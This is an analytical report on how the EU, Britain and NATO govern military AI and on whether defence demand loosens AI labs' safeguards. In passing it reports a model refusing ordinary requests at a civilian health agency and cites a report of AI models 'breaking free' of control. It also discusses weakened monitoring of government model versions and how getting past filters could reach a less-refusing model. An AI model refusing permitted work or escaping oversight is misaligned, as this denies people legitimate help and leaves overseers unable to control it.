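Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 2*). The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor, and whether or not anyone has modified the product.

Unlike the US exclusion for national security systems, the AI Act's exclusion doesn't list the functions it covers or make an exception for routine office software. An army that uses AI to choose which civilian clerks to interview normally has to follow M-25-21 in the United States, but in the EU its lawyers could argue that staffing a barracks is a defense purpose. That argument is harder to make if banks use the same product, because the Act excludes only systems used "exclusively" for military, defense or national security purposes.

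The Act's preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for AI in military activities. The first reason is hard to dispute, but the second is weaker because international law has many rules about whom soldiers may attack and very few about how to test software.

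The recital also covers products with both civilian and military uses. If a company sells road authorities a model that spots stalled vehicles, and an army later buys it to find enemy trucks, the army's use falls outside the Act. The company still has to meet any duties that come with its civilian sales, so the army may get useful documentation. But those documents would describe accuracy in tunnels and traffic jams, and the Act doesn't require anyone to test the model on trucks under camouflage netting.

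Suppose a company builds the model only for the army, and a police force borrows it to choose which drivers to question based on their travel patterns. The Act applies to the police even if the loan is temporary, and this would probably be a high-risk use. The police then have to make sure the model complies, which could be very difficult because the company had no duty under the Act to document the training data, some of which may be secret.

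A company that sells a model to both the army and civilian customers from the start must comply with the EU AI Act, although the army's own use remains excluded. A company that hopes to sell to the police later would be wise to write the civilian documentation early.

The hardest cases concern police work that a government describes as national security. Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, warns that national security is hard to distinguish in practice from public security, which the Act does cover. *Cop out*, a report on the Act's security exemptions by the campaign group Statewatch, lists possible uses of AI such as detecting "irregular travelling patterns" and assigning asylum seekers to detention centers. Statewatch knew of no one using AI for these purposes, but a government that wanted to would have a reason to call them national security.

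### What governs European military AI

Every EU member has ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of that protocol requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of each new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The protocol does not prescribe a procedure for this legal review or require states to publish the result. It is debatable whether a program that only recommends targets counts as a means of warfare, so Europe may have the same gap as the US directive on autonomous weapons.

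The European Defence Agency, which helps EU defense ministries develop equipment together, has tried to define what they should ask for in AI systems. Its working group's white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), covers definitions, law and requirements. The ministries approved it in December 2024.

The European Defence Agency's *TAID Annex 02 Trustworthiness Properties* may be the most practical part of its white paper for a buyer. It defines properties such as testability and suggests ways to measure them. For one property, testers would introduce errors, simulate attacks, and measure the resulting delays and deviations. Such a test is much more useful in a contract than a promise of "trustworthy AI". However, the white paper is not law, and ministries can ignore it.

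### JSP 936, Britain's military AI directive

Britain's main rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It covers language models for personnel work as well as software that recognizes objects in surveillance video or helps plan operations. It excludes search engines and low-risk office tools. It would cover a British version of the program that lists 200 buildings as possible targets, whereas the US directive probably does not cover such a program.

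JSP 936 has no list of forbidden systems. Officials instead judge how a system works and how people use it, and require "meaningful human control". Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons use a similar phrase, but the ministry achieves this control through "context-appropriate human involvement", a standard about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Under JSP 936, each main defense organization must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that the organization has suitable procedures and trained staff but does not test or certify systems. JSP 936 also recommends, but does not require, an ethics manager and an independent check for large or risky projects. Every year, each organization's board must send a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's top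 civil servants.

**Risk classes.** A project team assesses the ethical risk at the start and again after any material change. It combines the likelihood and impact of harm into one of five ratings, which determine who has to approve the project:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organization itself, which can delegate the decision |
| Major | A defense-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
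| Severe or critical | The second permanent under secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |

The rating measures the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended, so a team that is too optimistic about its safeguards can keep a decision from reaching senior officials. For example, a team might consider its targeting tool a severe risk, then lower the rating to moderate after adding an analyst to check every building. Its own organization could then approve the tool, even if the analyst turns out to have only ten seconds per building, which is too little time for the safeguard to work.

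The ministry gives "special attention" to AI used in weapons and to novel or contentious uses. But the text seems to require referral to its central AI policy unit only when the risk is high enough for top-level ownership, so here too an optimistic risk rating could let a system avoid referral.

Under JSP 936, the team must define the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a model that labels vehicles in drone video, these might include daylight, dry weather and a certain height. The team must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the results. Testers must cover the full range of conditions, including realistic edge cases, and show that the system behaves safely outside the defined conditions. After an update, they test both old and new behavior. JSP 936 sets no general pass mark, but where AI replaces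 a person or older software, the team must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable.

Britain's Ministry of Defence must have the same level of confidence in AI from a supplier as in AI it builds itself, as a minister confirmed in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). When the ministry buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle, it also has to identify the "military delta", the differences between civilian and military conditions, and test for any loss of performance. The EU's AI Act doesn't require this test when an army buys a civilian product.

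If a project cannot meet a requirement in JSP 936, the team can "tailor" the rules by assessing and managing the extra risk. JSP 936 sets no time limit on such exceptions and does not require anyone to tell Parliament about them. The ministry also calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state", so even its compulsory requirements are less firm than they look.

### JSP 936 in practice

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on the first year. Seventeen organizations had appointed senior officers, and over half had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. The ministry says its work is at a "formative stage" and its biggest problem is a shortage of qualified people. The report is fairly candid for a self-assessment, but it does not show whether any particular system passed its tests.

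A handbook that the Defence AI Centre published in 2026 gives suppliers more detailed help. It includes templates for model cards and for system cards, which record risks in the wider system around a model, according to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*. The handbook's section on law and ethics was unfinished when Whittaker wrote. The ministry's toolkit for rating ethical risk is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards. Outsiders can therefore see who approves a severe risk but not how a team decides that a risk is severe.

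Contracts are another weak point. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds that requirements such as monitoring a model "at an appropriate rate" have not become concrete contract terms. The Ministry of Defence's standard conditions on intellectual property were written for patents and technical documents and fit model weights badly. Since April 2026, a fast-track process for software and AI has aimed to award contracts in three months, while larger contracts used to take 6.5 years on average. The ministry tests models in realistic mission conditions at a pilot facility, the AI Model Arena, but CSIS notes that the facility has not been made permanent.

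The pressure for speed is growing. The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) promises frontier models "as soon as possible across all classifications". It also proposes exploring, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". Covering "any task" is the hardest part, as it is with a general chatbot.

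The letter also announces a taskforce for rapid AI delivery. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, an article by the campaign group Drone Wars, reports that ministers gave the taskforce £100 million and "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". It is unclear whether these exemptions affect JSP 936.

Drone Wars reports that the Ministry of Defence has replaced its AI ethics panel with an expert advisory group. The old panel included critics and members of civil society, while CSIS describes the new group as drawing on industry and academia. The old panel may not have been a strong check, since it did not meet between February and December 2025, according to the ministry's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025).

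*The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and more transparency. JSP 936 already formally requires testing, so the proposal would add most if it stopped the ministry from tailoring that requirement for itself. The paper also reports worries in Westminster about a "kill switch" in American technology. In June, the US export controls on Anthropic's models showed that these worries have some basis.

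### Civilian departments and transparency records

British civilian departments have plenty of guidance on AI. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a review of assurance in public services, analyzed 19 British documents, 15 of them from 2024 or later. Much of this guidance leaves departments to set their own thresholds. For instance, the UK government's *AI governance* tells teams to go ahead only if the likely benefits outweigh the risks, and to define an acceptable level of risk.

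The civilian approach is stricter than the military one in one respect. CDDO's *Reference Operating Model*, a template for public services, calls for independent assurance of high-consequence decisions, while JSP 936 only recommends it.

Civilian departments also have a clearer duty to publish. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a public record of any tool that interacts directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on decisions that affect them. This test is broader than the American "principal basis" test because it can cover a tool that only assists an official. A benefits agency would have to publish a record for a fraud score even if an investigator also weighed other evidence. The duty starts at the pilot stage.

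The Ministry of Defence is subject to this policy, whereas the US Defense Department is exempt from the civilian inventory. According to MLex's *Algo transparency reports issued by UK government departments* (2024), the ministry was among the bodies with published records by December 2024. The policy defines the public as people of any nationality in any place, so read literally, it could cover a targeting tool. But exemptions modeled on freedom of information law let the ministry withhold details for defense or national security reasons, or omit a tool whose existence is secret. The ministry should therefore publish a record for a recruitment chatbot but probably won't publish one for a targeting tool.

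Police forces do not have to publish records. The science and technology department (DSIT) lists only two police records, both public, in its *Response* to an information request.

The Ministry of Defence does not track all of its own office use of AI either. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI output. This does not necessarily breach JSP 936, which excludes low-risk office tools, but a policy paper could have much more influence than a routine email.

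### NATO's principles and its version of Maven

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They closely resemble the five the Pentagon adopted a year earlier, with lawfulness added. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a page from a company that sells compliance software, explains that the principles reach suppliers through procurement and program terms. Suppliers therefore need to know what each contract requires, since "governability" could mean anything from an off switch to a training course.

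A certification standard could make the principles easier to enforce. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing one for responsible AI in November 2024, according to the Ministry of Defence.

In March 2025 NATO's communications agency bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NATO said the purchase had taken only six months from the statement of requirements and the command planned to start using the system within 30 days.

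NATO does not seem to have published any test results for Maven or explained publicly how it applied the six principles to the system. It is also unclear whether the review board examined it. NATO could have tested Maven well despite the short timetable, because the US military had used it for years and could have shared its results. But American tests alone would not have been enough, because NATO's version serves staff from many countries, with different data and different national rules on strikes. NATO also bought Maven eleven months before the US military used it in its Iran campaign, and has not said publicly whether it has reassessed the system since.

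### Four points of comparison with the United States

The table compares the rules for military AI.

| | United States | Britain | European Union | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Presidential and department policy, with some duties in statute | A ministry directive with compulsory and recommended parts | No AI Act duties for exclusively military uses; members must review weapons under treaty law | Agreed principles, which reach suppliers through contracts |
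| Independent review | A testing office that Congress created; senior officials review some autonomous weapons | A separate team verifies models; an independent ethics check is recommended for large or risky projects | Up to each member state | A review board exists; its role in the Maven purchase is unclear |
| Exceptions | Several formal waivers, some with notice to Congress | Teams can tailor the rules if they manage the extra risk | Up to each member state | No public waiver procedure for the principles |
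| Publication | Main policies are public; the Defense Department is exempt from the AI inventory | The directive is public; transparency records have security exemptions | The white paper is public; states need not publish weapons reviews | The principles are public; no Maven test results are |

On paper, the United States has the strongest outside checks of the four, while Britain's directive covers more of the software that can influence a strike. Both countries' systems depend on having enough qualified staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

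## Whether defense demand weakens or strengthens safeguards at AI companies

OpenAI and Google once promised to stay out of much military work, and both now have agreements to put their models on the Defense Department's classified networks. Military demand may have weakened those promises, but both companies were also growing and competing for customers of every kind, which could have had the same effect. The effect of defense demand may also differ from one safeguard to another. For example, in a single year, a lab could delete a ban from its usage policy, leave its model's refusals unchanged, and tighten security around its weights.

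### Two deleted bans

Until January 2024, OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" use. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. The Intercept cites both changes as evidence of how far the industry has moved from its earlier commitments.

OpenAI and Google both changed their rules before the department gave them frontier AI awards, in June and July 2025 respectively. This timing is consistent with military demand causing the changes, since a company that expects a customer will remove obstacles to the sale first, but it is also consistent with other explanations. For example, a lab might drop a ban on all military use solely because the ban also rules out harmless work, such as a chatbot that helps army medics with paperwork. Outsiders would need the companies' internal records to tell these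 motives apart.

TechRadar reports that, according to several OpenAI employees, the Pentagon was already using the company's models while its ban on military use was in place. The Pentagon got access through Microsoft, which had a license to sell OpenAI's technology on its Azure cloud under different policies. Deleting the ban therefore mostly changed whether OpenAI could sell directly to the military.

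The ban's deletion applied to every customer, but it doesn't seem to have made the public product more willing to help with military tasks. In 2026, two years later, ChatGPT declined to rank drone targets for The Intercept, and the commercial version of GPT-5.4 Pro refused nearly a fifth of the WARBENCH scenarios. Nobody ran the WARBENCH test in 2023, so the refusal rate may have been higher before the deletion.

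Google kept some limits after it gave up the pledge. According to Tom's Hardware, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms in February 2026, after an internal ethics review. Two months later, Google signed a deal for classified work. An internal review can still stop a project, but employees and customers can't hold a company to standards they haven't seen.

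### Models that refuse less

The most direct evidence that military demand loosened a written rule is that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on Claude because the department asked it to. Negotiations then collapsed over the last two restrictions, so it is unclear whether the concessions ever took effect.

Relaxed refusals are harder to attribute to military demand. After Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, Anthropic worked to make the model usable for the agency's "mission and expertise", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic also gave private cyber defenders a version of its Mythos model with fewer safeguards than the public one. Labs seem to relax refusals for vetted experts in general, including soldiers. A virologist and a bomb disposal officer, for example, both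 have good reasons to ask questions that a public chatbot should refuse.

Anthropic can monitor its commercial service for harmful activity, but not Claude Gov, its version for national security users. Expertise does not explain this difference, and the likely reason is secrecy. Defense work, unlike most civilian work, therefore causes this loss of monitoring.

The disputed request for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" is evidence of defense demand for weaker safeguards, but it may not have weakened any. The phrase appears in a contract version numbered P00003. The Intercept also obtained a document, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version with that number. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and the department agreed to remove it. If so, OpenAI refused to weaken a technical safeguard, and the department still expanded its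 work with the company three weeks later.

The amendment of February 27 lets OpenAI place engineers with military users, including the combatant commands that run operations. These engineers might catch misuse that the company would otherwise never hear about, or they might spend much of their time removing model refusals that frustrate officers, even without a clause requiring it. The public documents do not show which is happening.

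### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA. It added Oracle a few hours later. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the approvals cover Secret networks and "Impact Level 7", a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Some of the companies already had contracts, while others were still settling the details. The department did not say what the models would cost or when they would be available.

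The companies' limits are only partly public:

| Company | What is known of its terms for classified work |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepts "any lawful use"; its limits refer to existing law and policy; says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms |
| Google | Accepts any lawful government purpose; has no veto over lawful operations; must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks |
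| Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA | Accepted terms similar to Google's, according to Fortune |
| SpaceX | No separate limits reported; Musk's AI company, xAI, had already accepted similar terms |
| Oracle, Reflection | Nothing beyond the department's statement that it may use the AI for lawful operations |

In Google's contract, as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the two sides agree that the AI is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not be used" for either "without appropriate human oversight and control". This limit is weak because "should not" states an expectation more than a duty, and the last phrase seems to permit both uses if a suitable person is supervising. Before the deal, Woo reported in The Information that Google had proposed additional language during the negotiations to prevent some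 uses of its AI.

The department's under secretary for research, Emil Michael, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that he wanted "diversity of supply". This is a reasonable aim for a military that had depended heavily on Claude, but it also gives any single lab less power to negotiate its terms.

Michael said the department had also sought out open-source models, which he called a new effort. If the department holds a model's weights on its own servers, its staff can retrain the model to refuse less without the developer's approval. A lab that negotiates hard over its filters now competes with open-source developers, who have no filters to negotiate.

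### Competition and the vendor's bargaining position

OpenAI and Google sold similar products to the Pentagon two months apart, and they claim the same red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes Google's contract as more permissive than OpenAI's, because Google agreed to adjust its safety settings on request. Military demand was much the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference by itself.

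Timing may explain why Google's contract was looser than OpenAI's. OpenAI signed on February 27, the day the department broke with Anthropic and badly needed a replacement. When Google signed on April 27, the department already had OpenAI and xAI. Each rival that signs may weaken a vendor's bargaining position, which would make later contracts looser. But two contracts are little evidence for this, and Google may have cared less about keeping control of its filters. The comparison also relies on press reports for Google's terms and on OpenAI's own description of its terms.

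Tillipman reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." Altman had a reason to say so, because a less careful rival makes OpenAI's own compromises look better. Hegseth also pointed to competition when he told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from.

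Anthropic's experience shows how quickly a rival can replace a vendor. The company had been negotiating to put Claude on the department's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil. By the end of August 2026, the platform offered Gemini, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Civilian customers can also pressure AI companies to loosen safeguards, since a law firm can drop a chatbot that refuses too often. But unlike a defense department, the firm can't ask a lab to accept every lawful use and then push its own suppliers to stop doing business with the lab if the lab refuses.

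### What the contracts are worth

Military income is unlikely to drive AI labs' decisions if it is a small part of their revenue, as it appears to be at Anthropic. The company's 2025 military agreement was capped at $200 million over two years, an average of $25 million a quarter. According to its November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026.

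The ceiling is only the most the department could spend. OpenAI's award has the same ceiling, but the department committed $1,999,998 at signing, according to a Department of War notice. Anthropic's award began with the same sum, according to *HQ08832590014*, an August 2025 record in the contract database HigherGov.

| | Per quarter | Share of Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Share a year later |
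|---|---|---|---|
| The $200 million ceiling | $25 million | 1.8% | 0.15% |
| The $2 million committed at signing | $0.25 million | 0.02% | 0.0015% |

HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* shows that by the end of March 2026, OpenAI's agreement had been extended by a year, to June 2027, but its potential value had risen by only one dollar. A separate agreement to train Cyber Command staff on an AI platform was worth up to $3.5 million (HigherGov's *HB00012690001*).

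These records understate the labs' military income because they omit what the labs earn when the department uses their models through Palantir or a cloud company, and the Anthropic record is too old to show later payments. Even so, a lab with $17 billion in quarterly revenue would be unlikely to change its policies for $25 million. That amount could matter a great deal to a young company like Reflection, so contract income may influence small vendors more than large ones.

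AI companies have also given the government their products for almost nothing. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, according to GSA (2025). This could be an ordinary introductory offer, since users who get used to a product tend to keep it. But government access can also help a company win other customers. OpenAI, for example, says it is deploying its models at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories. A company with such deployments can tell a hesitant bank that the government trusts it with sensitive work. It also gets to know the officials who write the rules on AI.

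The threat of exclusion gives the government far more leverage over a company than a contract does. Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures against it could cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic wanted to show the court a large injury, and its estimate can't be checked against actual losses because the court suspended the measures within a month. But if "multiple" means only two, the loss would be 20 times the agreement's yearly ceiling, so the threat would outweigh the contract even if the estimate were several times too high.

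AI companies can also have leverage over defense buyers, and a lab with the best model can refuse more of their demands than a lab with an ordinary one. The National Security Agency, for example, has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos despite the ban because few other models could do the same work.

### What the designation deterred

Soon after the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it. One partner stopped using Claude for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

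It is less clear that the designation made any other lab weaken a safeguard. According to Hegseth, the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns before he acted, so the threat may have had little to do with their later agreement to "any lawful use." Some labs also kept asking for limits. Within days of the designation, Altman asked the department for stronger wording on surveillance and got it, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that nobody had formally signed the new language. Google proposed its own restrictions in April.

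However, neither company refused to sign. A lab that would have rejected a deal in January might have accepted a weaker promise in April, and its negotiating records would be the only evidence of the change. The punishment did not make Anthropic itself give up either of its limits.

The effect on speech may be larger. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the September appeals court ruling for the government could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. A group of 38 employees at major AI companies similarly warned the district court that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

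A vendor that stays quiet in public can still bargain, but it loses the help of people outside the negotiations, and public pressure is one of the few things known to have strengthened a military AI contract.

### Employees and customers

OpenAI changed its surveillance wording after hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position and a boycott of ChatGPT helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. By then, OpenAI's agreement had brought in about $2 million in commitments. Losing even a small share of its paying users would have cost far more, so making some concession to the public made commercial sense.

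Employees had less success at Google. More than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking the company not to make the classified deal, but Google went ahead with it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, according to Fortune (2026). He criticized the contract for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

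The letter drew far fewer signatures than the 2018 protest against Project Maven, which Google later left. Some critics may have quit or decided that signing was pointless, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people objected. Either way, Google had less to fear from a protest once its competitors accepted similar terms, because an engineer who resigned over military work would find similar contracts at most other large labs.

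The two cases also differ in who objected. OpenAI faced customers who could quickly switch to Claude, while Google faced mainly its own staff. If this difference explains the results, public pressure will protect safeguards mainly at companies with a popular consumer product and an obvious alternative, and will do little at companies that sell only to governments.

### Where defense demand can strengthen safeguards

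Military customers most clearly ask for more than civilian ones on security, both in how they vet companies and in the cloud standards they require. Some of this added security reaches civilian agencies, because an authorization for sensitive unclassified work covers them too.

The benefit for ordinary users is less certain. A secure government cloud does not protect the copy of the weights on a lab's research servers. The security framework that Congress ordered for defense contractors could cover that copy, but it has no deadline. Labs also have their own reasons to guard their weights, which are worth billions to a rival, and California and the EU now require them to address security. It would therefore be hard to show that a lab adopted any particular security measure because of the Pentagon.

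The military also has good reason to want the robust, controllable models that the White House called for in NSPM-11. A model that invents coordinates endangers the soldiers who rely on it, and fixing this would also help surveyors. But commercial customers want reliable models too, and they spend much more on them. Military demand would strengthen safeguards most where civilian customers ask for little, such as resistance to an enemy who feeds a model false reports.

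Government testing could lead to improvements in the public versions of AI models. According to the district court, cloud companies and the department test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it does respond to the department's feedback. A deployed Claude model can't be patched like ordinary software, so a fix means training a new model, and Anthropic could use what it learned in the public version too.

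There is no public example of this, but that may only be because of secrecy. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Defense Department's AI center, told DefenseScoop that officials should have been more open about working with the four frontier labs to understand their testing and red-teaming. He said that while leading the center, he refused to discuss sensitive details but felt he owed people an account of how testing worked.

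In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to add a new filter to Fable 5, which strengthened safeguards for every civilian user. But the government was acting as a regulator worried about hackers, and it would presumably have done the same if the military had never bought a model.

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures that it kept secret, while the companies offered ideas so they could keep getting federal contracts. The desire for contracts could have made the companies more cooperative, but the immediate cause of the measures was models getting out of control. Outsiders can't judge whether the measures help without knowing what they are.

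Research funding has had the least effect on safeguards so far. The 2025 awards pay for prototypes of "frontier AI capabilities" for warfighting and office work rather than safety research, although the labs also agreed to forecast the risks of coming models. The Office of Naval Research helped pay for ARMOR 2025, the test of whether models know the law of war, which is useful but small. Bowne points out that commercial industry funds most AI development and does so for civilian uses. A defense grant can support a neglected topic, such as how models behave when reports conflict, but it will not change what a large lab spends most of its money on.

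### How much reached civilian users

Much of the loosening has applied only to separate government versions that the public doesn't use. The commercial Claude kept its stricter policy and live safeguards while Claude Gov ran with a looser policy and weaker monitoring. A lab can do this fairly easily because it can set policies and filters separately for each customer.

Refusal training is harder than filters to separate between military and public versions, since it is part of the model's weights. A lab in a hurry could train one model that refuses less and rely on filters to protect the public. Anyone who got around the filters would then reach a more compliant model. There is no evidence that a lab has done this for the military, but this is how a government request could weaken a public product without any visible change in policy.

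Civilian government employees are closer to the effects of defense demand than the general public is. The district court describes the 2025 deal with the General Services Administration as bringing Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts, while the agency's own announcement lists "Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government". If the court is right about the product, the deal offered people who process farm loans a version built for national security users, with little monitoring by its developer. The agency's draft clause on "any lawful Government purpose" would similarly extend the military's contract terms to civilian agencies. Because such a clause changes what an agency may do with a model, it could affect people outside government even if their own chatbots stayed the same.

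The break with Anthropic affected civilian agencies differently. Several dropped Claude within days, so their staff had to work with other models or none. The effect on safety depends on the replacement. The change probably made little difference for a clerk who summarizes letters, but an agency that had tested Claude on its own cases would have had to repeat those tests on any replacement.

Researchers could measure the effect of defense demand on public models fairly easily by rerunning the WARBENCH scenarios on the latest versions. WARBENCH tested models in January and February 2026, mostly before the new classified deals. If GPT and Gemini now refused much less often and Claude did not, the deals would be a plausible cause, since Anthropic signed none. Newer models differ in many other ways, so the test would also need civilian requests for comparison, such as questions about dangerous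 chemicals. If refusals fell across both sets, that would suggest the labs were trying to please their customers in general.
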